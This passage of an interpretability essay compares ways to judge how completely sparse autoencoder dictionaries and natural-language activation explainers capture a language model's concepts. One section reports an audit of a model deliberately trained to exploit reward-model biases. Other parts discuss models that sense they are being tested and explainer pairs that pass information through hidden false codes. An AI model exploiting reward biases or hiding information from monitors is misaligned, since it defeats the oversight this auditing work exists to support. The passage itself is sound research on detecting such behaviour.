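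These percentages can't be converted into a number of missing concepts. Suppose each missing feature accounts for 5% of the variance on the tokens where it appears. Then 660 features would make up the 3.3% in the table if each appears on one token in a thousand, but 660,000 would be needed if each appears on one in a million.

The error can help researchers look for concepts missing from the list. Engels and colleagues found that wide dictionaries mostly do badly on the same tokens as narrow ones, so a researcher could read the passages with the largest errors and try to name what they have in common.

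### Stitching dictionaries of different widths

Comparing a wider dictionary with a narrower one can reveal concepts that the narrower one lacks, even if nobody listed them beforehand. While browsing the latents near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, Templeton and colleagues found a group about earthquakes in their two larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, but nothing related among the nearest latents in the smallest.

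Leask and colleagues compare dictionaries of different sizes by stitching, which means inserting latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measuring the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it rises, the stitched dictionary is probably representing the same information twice. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they classify latents by cosine similarity. In GPT-2, a latent counts as novel if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller dictionary. Adding novel latents usually reduced the error.

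Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half as wide. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. These are the two dictionaries' reconstruction errors on text with and without that latent active:

| Dictionary | Latent inactive | Latent active | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
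| 1,536 latents | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |
| 768 latents | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |

The smaller dictionary is worse everywhere, but its disadvantage grows from 0.48 to 0.77 when the latent is active. The pattern is similar on average across all 657 latents. This is good evidence that the smaller dictionary lacked information about "make sure", a phrase that few people would think to put on a list.

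The 657 is less reliable as a count of missing concepts. Dictionaries retrained at the same width also have many latents without a close match, so some of the 657 would probably have appeared without a wider dictionary. Inserting latents also raises L0, which by itself tends to reduce error. Stitching in latents from a second dictionary of the same width would show how much of the improvement comes from these two causes.

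Stitching can't find a concept that both dictionaries lack. Every dictionary in the GPT-2 series was trained on the same web text, so a subject that is rare in that text could be missing from all of them.

### Estimating the total from two runs

Ecologists have a way to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and count the marked fish in a second catch. If the catches contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ fish and $m$ fish are in both, the estimated population is

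$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

This capture–recapture estimate could also apply to two training runs. If each run has 131,000 latents and they share 30%, as Paulo and Belrose found for Llama 3 8B, then

$$\hat{N} = \frac{131{,}000^2}{0.3 \times 131{,}000} \approx 437{,}000$$

No one seems to have published an estimate of this kind for SAEs, so the figure is only an illustration. It assumes that every feature is equally easy to find, which is clearly false.

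Unequal chances make the estimate too low. If feature $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of appearing in each run, independently, then with $N$ features the formula gives approximately

$$\hat{N} \approx N\,\frac{(\text{average of } p_i)^2}{\text{average of } p_i^2}$$

The fraction is 1 if all the chances are equal and smaller otherwise. For example, suppose a run has a 90% chance of finding each of about 43,000 features and a 5% chance of finding each of another 1.85 million. Each run would find about 131,000 features, and two runs would share 30% of them. The true total is 1.9 million, more than four times the estimate.

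Arbitrary splitting has the opposite effect. Suppose two runs each divide the same 100 cities among ten latents, but group them so differently that no latent in one run matches any in the other. Then $m$ is zero and the estimate is infinite, although both runs cover the same cities. The estimate also depends on the matching threshold. If a stricter threshold lowered the shared portion from 30% to 20%, the estimate would rise to 655,000.

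The estimated total also depends on how the dictionaries were trained, even though their training doesn't change the number of concepts in the language model. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of latents were stable across seeds with $k = 64$, 56% with $k = 128$ and almost none with $k = 256$. If these were the shares common to two runs, the estimated total would be 1.6 times the width at $k = 64$, 1.8 times at $k = 128$ and practically unlimited at $k = 256$.

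Correcting for frequency wouldn't be enough to fix this. In the same study, frequency alone predicted which latents were stable with an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.87 for six statistics from a single run.

### Tools that describe activations in words

At least one major research team now puts less emphasis on building a complete dictionary. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has moved towards nearer-term safety work, such as monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words.

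One alternative to a dictionary is a tool that writes a free-text description of an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built one from two copies of the language model in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The first copy reads an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. The researchers trained both copies to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. The rebuilt activations explained 60–80% of the variance in the originals. The descriptions can include any concept that the first copy can express.

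An audit of a deliberately misaligned model shows why this freedom can help. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent look for the root cause of this behavior. SAE latents pointed to individual biases but not to the general idea of reward-model bias, which the text reader often named directly. A coverage test based on the model's visible habits could have given the SAE a perfect score without checking for the concept that connected those habits.

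The text reader had an advantage because it started as a copy of the misaligned model, with that model's knowledge of the invented documents. Its success also depended on the layer, since readers trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the general idea.

The main problem with these tools is that their descriptions contain fabricated claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four readers that Anthropic had released for open models. The model's input text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions. But another language model, given only the descriptions, classified properties of that text with 79% to 86% accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims recurring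 across several tokens were more likely to be true.

A claim that the text doesn't support may still be correct about the activation. A model's activations may encode the possibility that it is being tested even when the text doesn't mention a test, and finding such information is a major reason to use these tools. But many of the errors are inventions. For example, given a sentence about a performer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one tool produced three other names.

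Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily make the descriptions more truthful. When Lek and colleagues trained readers for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate. The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes readers that started from deliberately bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe is about dogs. After training, these readers reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary readers, though over 99% of their statements were still implausible.

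So the two copies can communicate through a consistent but false code, much as a rotated dictionary can reconstruct activations without the right latents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is evidence against codes hidden in the wording, but the test wouldn't detect a reader that always wrote "dogs" for "baking", because the translation would still be about dogs.

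A description may also be true but draw little on the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses the objection that a reader can learn to guess and rewrite the text the model is processing. It uses models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The user message is the same for every secret word, so copying it can't reveal which word a model is hiding.

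Omissions are harder to interpret than false claims. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) lists limited supervision and information bottlenecks among the possible reasons why descriptions are incomplete or inaccurate. If a description of an activation doesn't mention London, the model may not represent London there, or the description's limited space may have been used for something else.

For coverage, these tools are therefore most useful for suggesting concepts to add to a list. A researcher could collect themes that recur across many descriptions, label new texts for each theme, and train a linear probe to check that the model represents it. They could then score the dictionary on the themes that pass. This avoids taking the list from the dictionary itself. However, each description is about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) long, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it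 impractical to describe every token in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. The model may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour trained into it.
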